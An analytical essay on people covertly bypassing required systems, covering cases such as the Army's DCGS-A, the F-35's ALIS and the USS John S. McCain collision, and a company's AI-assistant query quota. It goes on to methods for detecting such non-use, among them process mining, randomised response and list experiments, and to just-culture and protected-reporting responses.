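The Army's defence of its system wasn't reliable either. In 2012 it ordered staff to destroy an evaluation that favoured Palantir, and replaced it with a less favourable one. The next year its vice chief of staff, General John Campbell, told a senator that his son's brigade had asked for DCGS. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that the brigade had found DCGS inadequate and had asked for Palantir, after two roadside bombs killed six men. In 2016, the Army National Guard's intelligence office emailed officers, urging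 them to give members of Congress their views on a bill by Hunter that the Army opposed.

The complaints in the 2013 memo are more credible than most because the general who passed them on was defending the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But they can't show that Palantir was better overall. Brigadier General Harold Greene, who helped manage Army purchasing, said that Palantir did only a small part of what DCGS-A did, and the Army's critics did not really refute this. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wanted to compare DCGS-A with commercial products, but according to its *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013), it and the Army had not yet agreed on the test's content.

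In 2019, the Army chose Palantir to supply software for a later version of DCGS-A, and the soldiers who had preferred Palantir could reasonably feel vindicated. But the contract did not depend only on which software worked better, because Palantir had won a lawsuit in 2016 over the Army's failure to consider commercial products properly.

### What the testers found

Independent tests supported many of the complaints about the early version. DOT&E (2012) judged it not effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack. Operators doing important tasks faced a restart or failure about every eight hours.

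The layout was a more basic fault. The tools for combining intelligence reports were in a top-secret area, but most of the reports were classified only as secret. In the field, barbed wire and guarded entrances separated the two areas, so analysts had to keep moving people and data through security. The designers had apparently assumed that people would work a few steps apart. The Army had missed the problem in a laboratory test the year before, when a single secured door connected the areas.

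The Army then removed the top-secret part, and DOT&E judged the result at least as good as what units already had. By May 2015 the Army had a new version with tools in both areas, and a brigade spent two weeks testing it in a large exercise in Texas. Testers invented ten stories, such as a plot to assassinate a mayor, and hid clues to them among terabytes of other intelligence. Participants in daily review meetings concluded that the brigade had found the clues to all ten. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) could confirm the expected analysis for only seven, largely because the Army's test data were so disorganized, but it judged the new version effective.

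Soldiers avoided or distrusted parts of the system even in this successful test. DOT&E investigated some of their complaints, so the test provides the best evidence in this case on whether the users were right.

| What soldiers did or believed | Their reason | What DOT&E reported |
|---|---|---|
| Requested drones and other sensors with Excel and a chat program instead of the tool the Army had told them to use | A request took more than an hour with the tool and minutes without it | The tool also had no connection to the system that allocates sensors across the armed services |
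| Took weather forecasts from an Air Force website | DCGS-A's forecasts were wrong | The weather tool accepted only four-letter station codes, and the Air Force sent three-letter ones |
| Went back to older programs for handling reports from human sources | The new tool kept failing | Two failures had destroyed about 130 hours of work |
| Complained that updating databases took hours | They thought the system was slow | They had chosen a slow method, and another would have cut two hours to 15 minutes |
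| Distrusted the target locations that DCGS-A sent to the artillery | The locations seemed inaccurate | The software itself did not seem to be the cause, but delays might have been |

A substitute can sometimes reveal an exact fault, as the weather officer's choice of website did. The complaint about slow databases was more misleading. The soldiers' method opened a new connection for every item, so a file with 951 items needed 951 connections, while the other methods needed only one. Soldiers had chosen this method because they wanted to run updates whenever the network was quiet and didn't know they could schedule a faster update for a minute or two later. An engineer who heard only that updates took hours might have bought a faster network, but network speed made no noticeable difference when DOT&E had the methods tested at three speeds.

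The target locations may have been wrong for a different reason than the soldiers thought. DCGS-A typically took about 30 minutes to turn an incoming report into a message for the artillery. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 km/h would travel 5 km, far more than the 500 metres of error that the system allowed for. A location that was accurate when the report arrived would therefore be useless by the time the artillery got it. DOT&E didn't have the data to confirm this explanation.

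The test also partly supported Ballard's view that soldiers needed more training. This brigade had received as much training as an average unit gets in 18 to 24 months, and it used the system well. But on a standard usability questionnaire, where 70 is an acceptable score for commercial products, soldiers gave DCGS-A between 49 and 50 in all three surveys. More experience apparently did not make the system seem easier to use. It also still failed often, with the brigade's main server running for an average of 28 hours between failures. The Army had once required 160 hours, but dropped the requirement after the 2012 test.

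Opinions of the system also depended on rank. The brigade commander was enthusiastic and said it produced useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. Battalion staff, who were closer to the fighting, found it much less helpful. Some couldn't fight and update the database at once, so they tracked the battle with pencil and paper and entered the information afterwards. Anyone who later read the database's record of the battle might not have realised that the battalion had fought it without DCGS-A.

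The battalion staff did not hide this from the testers, and most other non-use of DCGS-A was also open. Units complained to generals, asked for other software and wrote to Congress. The unit that took the system to get its laptops came closest to covert non-use, but its officer put the plan in writing, and it is unclear whether senior leaders knew of the plan.

### The F-35's maintenance records

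Mechanics who work on the F-35 fighter were required to use the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, which manages the aircraft's maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. ALIS often classified aircraft as not ready to fly when the mechanics believed they were safe. Many parts have an electronic record that shows, among other things, how long the part can stay in service. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft is ready to fly only when ALIS holds a complete set of these records.

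In *F-35 Sustainment*, Maurer (2020) told Congress what its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had learned from users at five of the ten American F-35 sites. Users at all five said records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing, so ALIS marked aircraft as grounded when mechanics knew the parts were properly installed and safe. One site had up to 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. Users there said squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty records.

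People at all five sites also kept their own records, including inspection deadlines, because they didn't always trust ALIS. Nobody required these records. At one site, keeping them took an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three to five people, and pulled mechanics away from other maintenance.

Squadron leaders tended to treat the warnings as clerical errors, though practice varied by site and by type of part. One commander generally made mechanics correct the data before a flight, but said that in a war his squadron would fly anyway and accept the risk. Senior officials agreed that ALIS was performing badly, but the Department of Defense had not decided how well it should perform, so testers mainly checked whether each version was better than the last. GAO had recommended setting performance targets in 2014. In 2020, the department announced that it would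 replace ALIS.

GAO's evidence on false warnings comes mostly from users, and it is hard to tell how many of the aircraft that flew despite a warning were safe. A mechanic can see that a part is correctly installed, but not how many flying hours it has left. If the electronic record is corrupt, mechanics have to get that number from another source, such as a squadron's spreadsheet. Users at one site worried that they might overlook something critical when they tracked aircraft this way.

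They also worried about ignoring a real warning. If an aircraft already has 20 false warnings, a real one for a part that is about to wear out looks much like the rest. Alert fatigue makes this mistake more likely, but even a careful person could make it, because when ALIS has no valid record for a part, rereading the warning won't show how much life the part has left.

Bypassing ALIS also made the harm caused by the system look smaller. At one site, problems with ALIS grounded aircraft for 16,221 hours in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours. Another site reported 3,264 hours, or 0.5%. Neither figure includes aircraft that squadron leaders flew despite a warning, or those that mechanics got ready by working around ALIS. The other eight American sites did not track these hours, so the effect on the whole fleet is unclear. GAO had earlier attributed most of the fleet's poor performance to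 shortages of spare parts.

Some of the bad data apparently came from contractors. According to Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions*, the Pentagon's testing office found that contractors did not use ALIS for their own work and so did not always enter information correctly. A contractor's employee who mistypes a part's record may never notice, because the warning appears later on a squadron's screen. If mechanics then keep their own spreadsheets, they too have less reason to correct ALIS. The stock system at the Athens plant got worse in a similar way when its staff stopped updating it.

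Little of this was secret within a squadron. Its leaders authorised the flights, so those decisions were overrides rather than covert non-use, and mechanics described their spreadsheets to auditors. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) notes that the agency had reported time-consuming workarounds as early as 2014. The non-use was hidden mainly in the statistics, since an official who looked only at aircraft availability would have seen the results of the workarounds but not the faults behind them.

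### The steering system on the USS John S. McCain

Ten sailors died in August 2017 when the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. The captain had put the ship's steering system into a mode that removed a safeguard.

The McCain had a touch-screen system for controlling steering and speed. The Navy's written guidance described computer-assisted steering as the normal mode, but crews could choose a backup manual mode with fewer automated functions. The guidance seems to have left captains some freedom, because investigators later recommended a permanent instruction to use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies.

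Crews on the McCain and similar destroyers often used backup mode, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, that his crew was more comfortable with backup mode and that it gave more direct control. He did not cite the system's recent faults as a reason.

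Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, put more weight on those faults. The system had raised 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. On the night of the collision, Sanchez ordered backup mode within about a minute of another false alarm. He and two other captains had also agreed that the automated functions were too complicated for crowded waters. These explanations are compatible, since a captain may well feel more comfortable with less automation after months of false alarms.

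In normal mode, moving control of the steering from one station to another required sailors at both stations to confirm the transfer. In backup mode, one station could take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. This also meant that one person could take control by accident.

About 45 minutes after Sanchez ordered backup mode, he noticed that his helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He told a sailor at the next station to take over speed control. During the transfer, someone also transferred the steering, apparently without realising. When the helmsman turned the wheel and nothing happened, he reported that he had lost steering. Each man's screen showed which station had control, but in small green text.

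Transferring the speed controls had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn harder to the left. The tanker struck the ship 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report, although the steering equipment had worked throughout.

The Navy treated the collision largely as a breach of duty. According to Miller and colleagues, it faulted Sanchez and his officers for lax training and for having too few sailors on watch. Sanchez at first faced a homicide charge, which the Navy later withdrew, and in the end he admitted dereliction of duty. So did the chief petty officer whose job was to teach sailors to use the system, and who had received at most an hour of instruction on it.

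The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the Navy. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists the use of backup mode as a contributing factor. According to the board's detailed findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, the touch-screen design also made the crew's errors more likely, the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and the crew were badly short of sleep.

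The bypass was therefore a sign of poor design and also dangerous in itself. Sanchez had good reason to distrust the system, but backup mode did not restore the ship's old controls. His crew still had to use the same confusing screens, now without the step that required two people to agree. Someone who distrusts a system may be safer avoiding it altogether than using it with some of its protections turned off.

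Computer-assisted mode would probably have prevented the accidental steering transfer. The crew would still have been tired and would not have known how to transfer the speed controls, but a helmsman with working steering could have turned right to counter the uneven thrust from the propellers. The NTSB found that even in backup mode, the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed an emergency button on the bridge that returned steering to the helm. Many of them thought the button sent control to the back of the ship. A single accident can't establish how much backup mode raised the risk, since other destroyers had often used it.

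Sanchez gave the order openly on the bridge, and captains discussed the habit with one another. The habit resembles the practical drift that Snook described, because crews routinely used backup mode while the written guidance still defined normal operation differently. But these conversations did not produce reports that the Navy's engineers could act on. According to Miller and colleagues, a Navy database for tracking problems with major ship systems had no reports mentioning the navigation system until 2018, the year after the collision.

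When the Navy finally asked its crews, they overwhelmingly said they preferred mechanical controls, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*. In 2019 the Navy announced it would bring back physical throttles and traditional steering controls. Miller and colleagues describe a seven-year plan to put physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones. A sailor can see and feel whether two levers are level, so physical throttles should make uneven propeller thrust easier to notice. They won't stop one station from taking over steering by accident, so crews will still need the two-person check that backup mode removed.

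## How hidden non-use can be detected

Commander Sanchez told investigators why he preferred backup mode, but people who hide their non-use have a reason not to disclose it. An organisation that suspects covert non-use can study usage patterns, search event logs, survey staff in a way that keeps each person's answer private, or send someone to observe and talk to them. Each method misses some kinds of covert non-use, and each can produce convincing but incorrect results.

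### Usage patterns under a 200-query rule

The most complete evidence on sham use comes from the medical-device company that required 200 queries a month. Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong obtained the text and time of every query its staff sent to the company's AI assistant between March and December 2025.

The company, which operates across China, opened the assistant to about 5,000 sales, research, technical and administrative staff on 1 March. Only 14.8% tried it that month. From April, each employee had to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a formal warning the first time, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. A simple count of queries would have identified the rest, so their non-use was not hidden.

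The people who did use it often seem to have been filling a quota. When an employee sent any queries in a month, the total was exactly 200 in 12% of cases and no more than 220 in 95%. If people had asked questions only when they needed answers, some would have sent 300 or 500. Queries also increased at the end of the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays for 7% to 8%. In addition, 31% of queries either repeated word for word something the same employee had asked that month or were unrelated to work. A language model classified which queries were related to work, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000.

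These signs are stronger evidence about the company as a whole than about any one person. An employee may repeat a question to get a better answer. The assistant displayed a running total, so someone who had asked 190 useful questions could easily have added ten silly ones and stopped at 200.

Usage patterns also cannot be used to identify anyone who fakes use well. Gong and colleagues could not observe what employees did with the answers, so someone who sent 230 varied, sensible questions and ignored every reply would have looked like an exemplary user.

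### What happened when the company halved the target

Staff complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without examining the queries. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July, eight switched between August and December, and 15 enforced the old target all year.

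This confusion let Gong and colleagues compare the change in queries at branches that had switched to the new target with the change over the same months at branches that had not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the researchers had only compared June with July, they could have mistaken the effect of summer holidays for the effect of the new target. Suppose employees in one branch go from 100 queries a month to 65 after it switches, while those in a branch that keeps the old target go from 100 to 94. The new target then accounts for a fall of 35 − 6 = 29 queries.

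The method assumes that the branches would have changed in parallel without the switch, which nobody can check directly. But their usage and sales had followed similar trends beforehand, and neither a branch's staff nor its earlier usage predicted when it switched.

| Monthly outcome | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries per employee | 28.7 fewer (a 30% fall) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
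| Other queries, all related to work | 2.7 fewer, which could be chance |
| Sales per salesperson | 7% higher |

Repeated or off-task queries therefore made up about 90% of the fall. The estimate for other queries is imprecise, and employees could have sent up to 12 fewer a month or a few more. The sales result covers more than 500 salespeople but only eight branches, although it stayed similar when Gong and colleagues left out any one branch. They don't know whether sales rose because staff wasted less time on filler or because they asked better questions.

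Relaxing a mandate is one way to test for hidden non-use. Under a mandate, the usage count includes both queries that people would send anyway and queries they send only because of the rule. When the mandate is relaxed, mainly the second kind should disappear. An employer could run this test deliberately by lowering the target in randomly chosen offices, and nobody would have to confess or accuse a colleague.

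The test may reveal filler that a content check would miss. Employees whose totals had clustered near 200 also cut their work-related queries when the target fell to 100. Some of those queries may have been padding that looked sensible, but others may have been useful questions that people stopped asking once they reached the new target.

Employees still gamed the target after it was lowered. They sent exactly 100 queries in 11% of the months when they used the assistant, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. But they exceeded the target by more than 10% in 25% of those months, compared with 5% under the old rule.

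Lifting a requirement to see whether use falls is a test better suited to a chatbot quota than to a safety check. If a hospital stopped requiring barcode scans and nurses scanned less, the hospital would learn that they had been scanning because they had to, but not whether the scans were preventing errors. Patients would bear the risk of the experiment.

### Searching event logs for workarounds

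An event log can sometimes show whether someone skipped a step or did it out of order, which a count of queries can't. Process mining uses the timestamped entries in such a log to reconstruct how people did a piece of work. In *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues adapted it to look for workarounds. Their method, SWORD, uses 22 patterns, such as a missing step, a step that someone immediately repeats, or a long delay between an event and its entry in the log. Nine require detailed knowledge of the procedure, such as how many pain scores a patient needs before discharge. The other 13 can be used without it, mostly by comparing each case with what is usual.

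Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to check the dose of a risky drug and record their checks. The log for one patient, which process miners call a trace, might look like this:

| Time | Event | Staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Drug prescribed | Doctor A |
| 14:31:05 | First dose check recorded | Nurse B |
| 14:31:09 | Second dose check recorded | Nurse B |
| 14:33:40 | Drug given | Nurse B |

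This trace would stand out because one person recorded both checks and only four seconds passed between them. If the gap averages 95 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30, this gap is (4 − 95) ÷ 30, or about three standard deviations below average. SWORD ranks cases by such scores, and someone who knows the work then examines those at the top.

The expert is necessary because the log does not record people's reasons. The trace would be the same whether a second nurse checked the dose and called out "fine" from across the room or Nurse B invented the second check. Van der Waal and colleagues count a deviation as a workaround only if the person still pursues the goal of the procedure, so they would include the first case but exclude the second as deception. SWORD may still detect some deception by accident, but a person who wants to deceive will try to leave an ordinary-looking trace. Van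 der Waal and colleagues mention that nurses share passwords to save time. If Nurse B entered the second check under a colleague's name after a minute and a half, neither pattern would flag it.

The group tested SWORD on a week of records from the emergency room and the stroke ward of a university hospital in Utrecht. The records covered 341 emergency visits and 31 ward patients and were detailed enough to check for nine of the 13 patterns. One doctor from each department then spent an hour and a half discussing the most unusual cases. They identified 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency room and four on the ward. Earlier studies based on interviews and observation had taken 20 to 30 hours of experts' time.

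One of the 11 came close to covert non-use. An emergency visit seemed to have lasted more than three days, although patients always leave within 24 hours. Staff could not discharge a patient in the system until they had entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones, such as a pain score for someone with breathing trouble. When the department was busy, staff sent patients home and listed them as elsewhere in the hospital until somebody had time to enter the checks. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024) describes free software for applying the method. It reports what was probably the same practice in a public data set, where one patient had a second triage entry more than a day after arriving.

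Comparing cases in an event log with the average can reveal non-use only while most people follow the procedure. Van der Waal and colleagues note that a workaround can become more common than the official way. If nine nurses in ten recorded both checks themselves, the average gap between the checks would be a few seconds, and the nurse who waited for a colleague would look like the one deviating from procedure.

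Suspiciously fast entries are also harder to find than slow ones. In Utrecht, most patterns picked out unusually high values and few low ones, because a delay can be very long but can't be less than zero. If the standard deviation in the example were 100 seconds instead of 30, even two checks recorded in the same second would be less than one standard deviation below average. Some non-use also leaves no trace. When a nurse phones the pharmacy instead of looking up a prescription in the system, the log shows neither the call nor that a search was skipped.

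### Asking without learning who did it

An employer could ask staff whether they use the required system, but staff may lie if they think a manager could see their answers. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) describes a solution that Warner proposed in 1965. The person answering tosses a coin or rolls a die that nobody else can see, and the result helps determine the answer, so a "yes" may be an admission or may only reflect the toss or roll. *Assessing health workers’ revenues and coping strategies in Nigeria* describes a survey that used this method to ask about misconduct at work, including selling drugs to patients and pilfering supplies.

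Suppose a large company asks 600 randomly chosen employees whether, in the past month, they recorded work as done with the required assistant when it wasn't. Each rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes and anyone who rolls a six must say no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. R Documentation's manual page for *power.rr.test*, a program that helps plan such surveys, uses the same proportions in its example.

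If 180 people (30%) say yes, about 100 of them did so because they rolled a one. That leaves 80 admissions among the 400 people who had to tell the truth, or 20%. In general, if λ is the share who say yes, the estimated share of non-users is

(λ − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

The die protects people but makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 600) ÷ (2/3) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. For a direct question that everyone answered honestly, it would be √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 600), or 1.6 points. The company would need nearly 1,800 employees to get the same precision with the die. But if half of the non-users lied in answer to the direct question, it would give an estimate of about 10% with a standard error of only 1.2 points, which would be precise and wrong.

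The estimate also depends on people following the instructions, and some who roll a one may refuse to give the required yes because it feels like confessing. If a quarter of those who rolled a one said no instead, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 14%.

Tests against known facts give mixed results. In 2011, voters in Mississippi rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, had interviewers phone people in 19 counties who had voted in that election. Asked directly, only about 30% said they had voted against the amendment, while 19% refused to answer or said they didn't know. The actual share who voted against it in those counties was 65%. Randomised response, using a coin, gave a much closer estimate.

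About 8% of people wrongly answered "no" to a practice question, and a mistaken "no" to the real question would have moved the estimate towards the truth. But Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for signs of this in the county results and found none.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, reported less favourable results for randomised designs. They had online workers play a dice game for a $2 bonus. In one version, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but only one prediction in six should have been correct, and the surplus of reported wins implied that about 25% of players had cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheats admitted it, and a randomised design much like the one above did no better. Another variant got nearly 30% of the cheats to admit it, but also wrongly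 counted about 11% of honest players as cheats. A researcher comparing only the totals would have thought this variant the best method, because its estimate was closest to 25%.

Staff surveys usually resemble the online study more than the phone interviews, so an employer shouldn't assume that rolling a die will make people answer honestly. *Topic sensitivity still affects honest responding* tested randomised response in Tanzanian villages by asking people to answer on behalf of fictional characters. Even then, the topic's sensitivity affected how honestly they answered. A practice question with a known answer, like the one in Mississippi, would at least show how many employees misunderstand the instructions.

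### List experiments

A list experiment also protects people by asking them only for a number. The employer randomly divides staff into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and each person reports how many are true but not which ones. The other group gets the same list plus a statement about bypassing the assistant. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, the difference of 0.2 implies that about 20% of staff have bypassed it.

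*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People (2022)* lists three assumptions behind this calculation: people are assigned to groups at random, adding a statement doesn't change their answers to the others, and nobody lies. Its reasons for preferring list experiments to randomised response are that people trust them more and that they are easier to run online. Anyone who reports that all five statements are true still reveals the bypass, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

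List experiments also need large samples. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of one item in their counts, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. An estimate of 20% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 36%.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines participants in paid online research who may secretly use ChatGPT to help with their answers. This is nearly the reverse of covert non-use, but it is similarly hard to measure. In a survey of 2,500 workers, 11.3% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI for a study. The estimate from a list experiment was 14.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

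Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, and found that 68.4% of these workers had used it for at least one study. About 63% of the people surveyed also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they used it for studies at the same rate as the 408 workers, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had done so, which is three times the estimate from the list.

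ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions by those 408 workers, so many survey respondents may have forgotten using it or thought one occasion too trivial to count. Fear may therefore not be the main reason for the gap. Indirect questions can't correct for forgetting, so an employer would do better to ask about the past month than whether someone has "ever" bypassed a system.

The share of people who bypass a system can be a poor guide to the share of tasks on which they do so. About two-thirds of these workers had used ChatGPT, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the submissions it helped with. Managers who want to correct a tool's measured effect on errors need the share of tasks, so they should also ask survey respondents how often they bypass the tool.

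### Watching and interviewing people

Observers can see what a log leaves out, such as the call to the pharmacy. Researchers in the barcode study combined logs with observation partly for this reason. People may behave differently when watched, though the Dutch nurses kept using workarounds while observers followed them. This suggests that people don't bother to hide what everyone around them does. But an office worker who secretly ignores an AI assistant would probably open it if someone sat down beside her, and the observer still could not tell whether its answer had influenced her.

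Interviews can reveal people's reasons if they trust the interviewer. Spending more time with fewer people is one way to build that trust. In *Measuring the measurement error*, Blattman, Gonwa and colleagues (2014) checked survey answers about crime, drug use, gambling and homelessness. Trained local researchers spent several days talking with and observing a random sample of the respondents. An employer could check a staff survey in the same way, using outside interviewers who withhold respondents' names from managers.

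Such interviewers should explain at the start what they would have to report, including any immediate danger to a patient. If they promised confidentiality and later broke that promise, they would ruin the next round of interviews. They also can't take every answer at face value, since people may blame the software or leave out what they falsified.

Interviews work well with logs. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021) used interviews, observation and process mining to study eight workarounds by nurses in a Dutch hospital. They showed that researchers can use event data to check whether workarounds they already know about are occurring. This helps with workarounds that have become normal, which a search for unusual cases may miss. Once a nurse has explained that everybody records both dose checks alone, an analyst can count those cases directly.

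### Whether monitoring teaches people to hide better

The dice experiment offers some evidence against the common objection that monitoring will only make staff better at concealment. In its other version, players won if a digital die on the website showed a six. The experimenters didn't say that they were recording the rolls, but they obviously could. Only about 5% of players cheated, compared with 25% when nobody could catch them. Those who did cheat were also more likely to admit it, and about 70% did so when asked directly.

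However, these players had only one way to cheat, while employees can often switch to a method that is harder to detect. At the medical-device company, the cluster of totals moved from 200 to 100 when the target did, so staff were closely watching the number it enforced. If the company had started punishing repeated questions and totals of exactly 200, an employee could have asked another chatbot to write 207 varied questions about medical devices. The figures would have improved without anyone making better use of the assistant.

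Monitoring is therefore most likely to work when faking the record takes about as much effort as doing the work. A nurse who must scan a wristband locked to the patient's arm saves little effort by skipping the identity check. A chatbot quota is very easy to meet without real use, because a fake query takes seconds.

People can also evade a check that covers only part of their work. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the research platform's AI detector covers only questions that people answer in their own words. In about half of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, it had helped with at least some multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed-format questions.

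An organisation may learn most from signs that it hasn't yet made into targets. The medical-device company rewarded the number of queries and didn't check their content before lowering the target, so staff had little reason to disguise their filler. It could have told them that it analysed queries for whole branches, without saying which patterns it looked for. Secretly reading everyone's queries would probably also work for a while, but staff who found out might do more of their work on personal chatbots.

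### Measuring a unit without identifying a person

An organisation can often estimate how common non-use is in a department from evidence too weak to accuse any individual. Suppose 50 of a department's 1,000 employees secretly bypass a system, and a search of the log flags 80% of them but also 10% of the employees who use the system properly. The search will flag 40 non-users and 95 proper users, so a flagged employee is more than twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

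Yet the department can still recover the right total. The search flagged 13.5% of employees, and the estimated share of non-users is

(0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%.

This is the same correction as in the die survey, except that it adjusts for errors in the search instead of chance in the die roll. It works only if the department knows both error rates. The department could estimate them through confidential interviews with a random sample of flagged and unflagged employees, if those employees answer honestly.

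Analysts can do much of this work without names. Van der Waal and colleagues replaced the identities of patients and staff with random codes as early as possible, and their patterns still worked because they depended only on whether the same person had done two things. Codes protect people less in small units, where anyone with the rota can identify a nurse who covers every Tuesday night.

Randomised response has the opposite problem in small units. In a team of eight, the standard error of the die survey would be about 24 percentage points, making the result almost useless. Even in the survey of 600, the die only partly conceals who the non-users are. About 100 of the 180 employees who said yes would be non-users, including 20 who had rolled a one. A manager who could see individual answers would therefore know that anyone who said yes was probably a non-user. If the manager began questioning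 those employees, others would soon hear about it and have good reason to say no in the next survey, whatever they rolled.

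## How an organisation can respond

Covert non-use can be both a safety warning and misconduct, so a manager who discovers it has to judge the system and the person separately. For example, a pharmacist may be right that a dosing program is unsafe for children and still have entered made-up patient weights to get past it.

| | A competent colleague would have done the same | A competent colleague would not have |
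|---|---|---|
| The system does badly on the bypassed cases | A safety warning: repair the system | Both: repair the system and deal with the person's conduct |
| The system does well on them | Look for another cause, such as workload, training or fear for jobs | Probably misconduct |

### Just culture and the substitution test

The question about colleagues comes from James Reason, who describes a just culture as a workplace where people trust that they can report safety problems but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason rejects "no-blame" policies because they ignore people who wilfully and repeatedly take dangerous risks. He says that aviation organisations that have tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events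 to be blameworthy, though this figure is a general impression rather than a study result.

An investigator applies Reason's substitution test by imagining someone with similar experience and qualifications in the person's place, and asking whether that substitute would have acted differently given how things looked at the time. The investigator can also ask real colleagues what they would have done. If others would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is inappropriate.

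Reason's own decision tree uses this test for errors. When someone has knowingly broken a procedure, Reason instead considers whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it wasn't, he calls the act a system-induced violation. If it was, he calls it a possibly reckless violation. Covert non-users know they are departing from the procedure, so an investigator should ask both what their colleagues would have done and whether they could have followed the procedure.

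Passing the substitution test doesn't make a practice safe. If every nurse on a ward scans copied wristbands, each of them passes the test, but a patient can still get the wrong drug. Colleagues may also protect one another, so it helps to ask people who do the same job elsewhere.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in his book *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where it is drawn. Who draws it is a particular problem with required AI, because the manager who judges the staff may also have chosen the system. Dekker later proposed starting by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. After a covert bypass, a patient may need an explanation and the staff may need a tool that works.

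### How protected reporting works

People are more likely to admit to a bypass if someone other than their employer receives the report. American aviation has had such an arrangement since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, has NASA collect safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a report:

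1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else describes the problem on a form, which has a separate strip for their name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If they need more information about any other report, they use the strip to contact the person.
4. They stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof of the report, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else in the report that could identify someone.
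5. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA after removing the identifying details, and they publish regular findings.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a person who proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and been the person's first in five years.

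This waiver does not cover deliberate departures from the rules, so it would not help most covert non-users. A mechanic who reported skipping a required computer check would stay anonymous, but an inspector who found out independently could still punish him. An employer who copied the scheme would have to extend the waiver to well-meant deliberate departures if it wanted staff to admit to them.

### What happened in Denmark

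Denmark's protection is broader. In August 2001, a law required aviation staff to report safety problems, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecution based on them. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, air traffic controllers are immune from punishment if they report within 72 hours, unless the event involves an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by substance abuse. These exceptions don't seem to include deliberate shortcuts.

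Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, up from 15 the year before. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) gives a similar figure for 2002: about 24% of the 3,617 reports the aviation authority received, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control.

The rise from 15 to 980 reports overstates how much more willing controllers became to report the same kind of event. Reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports were apparently about kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

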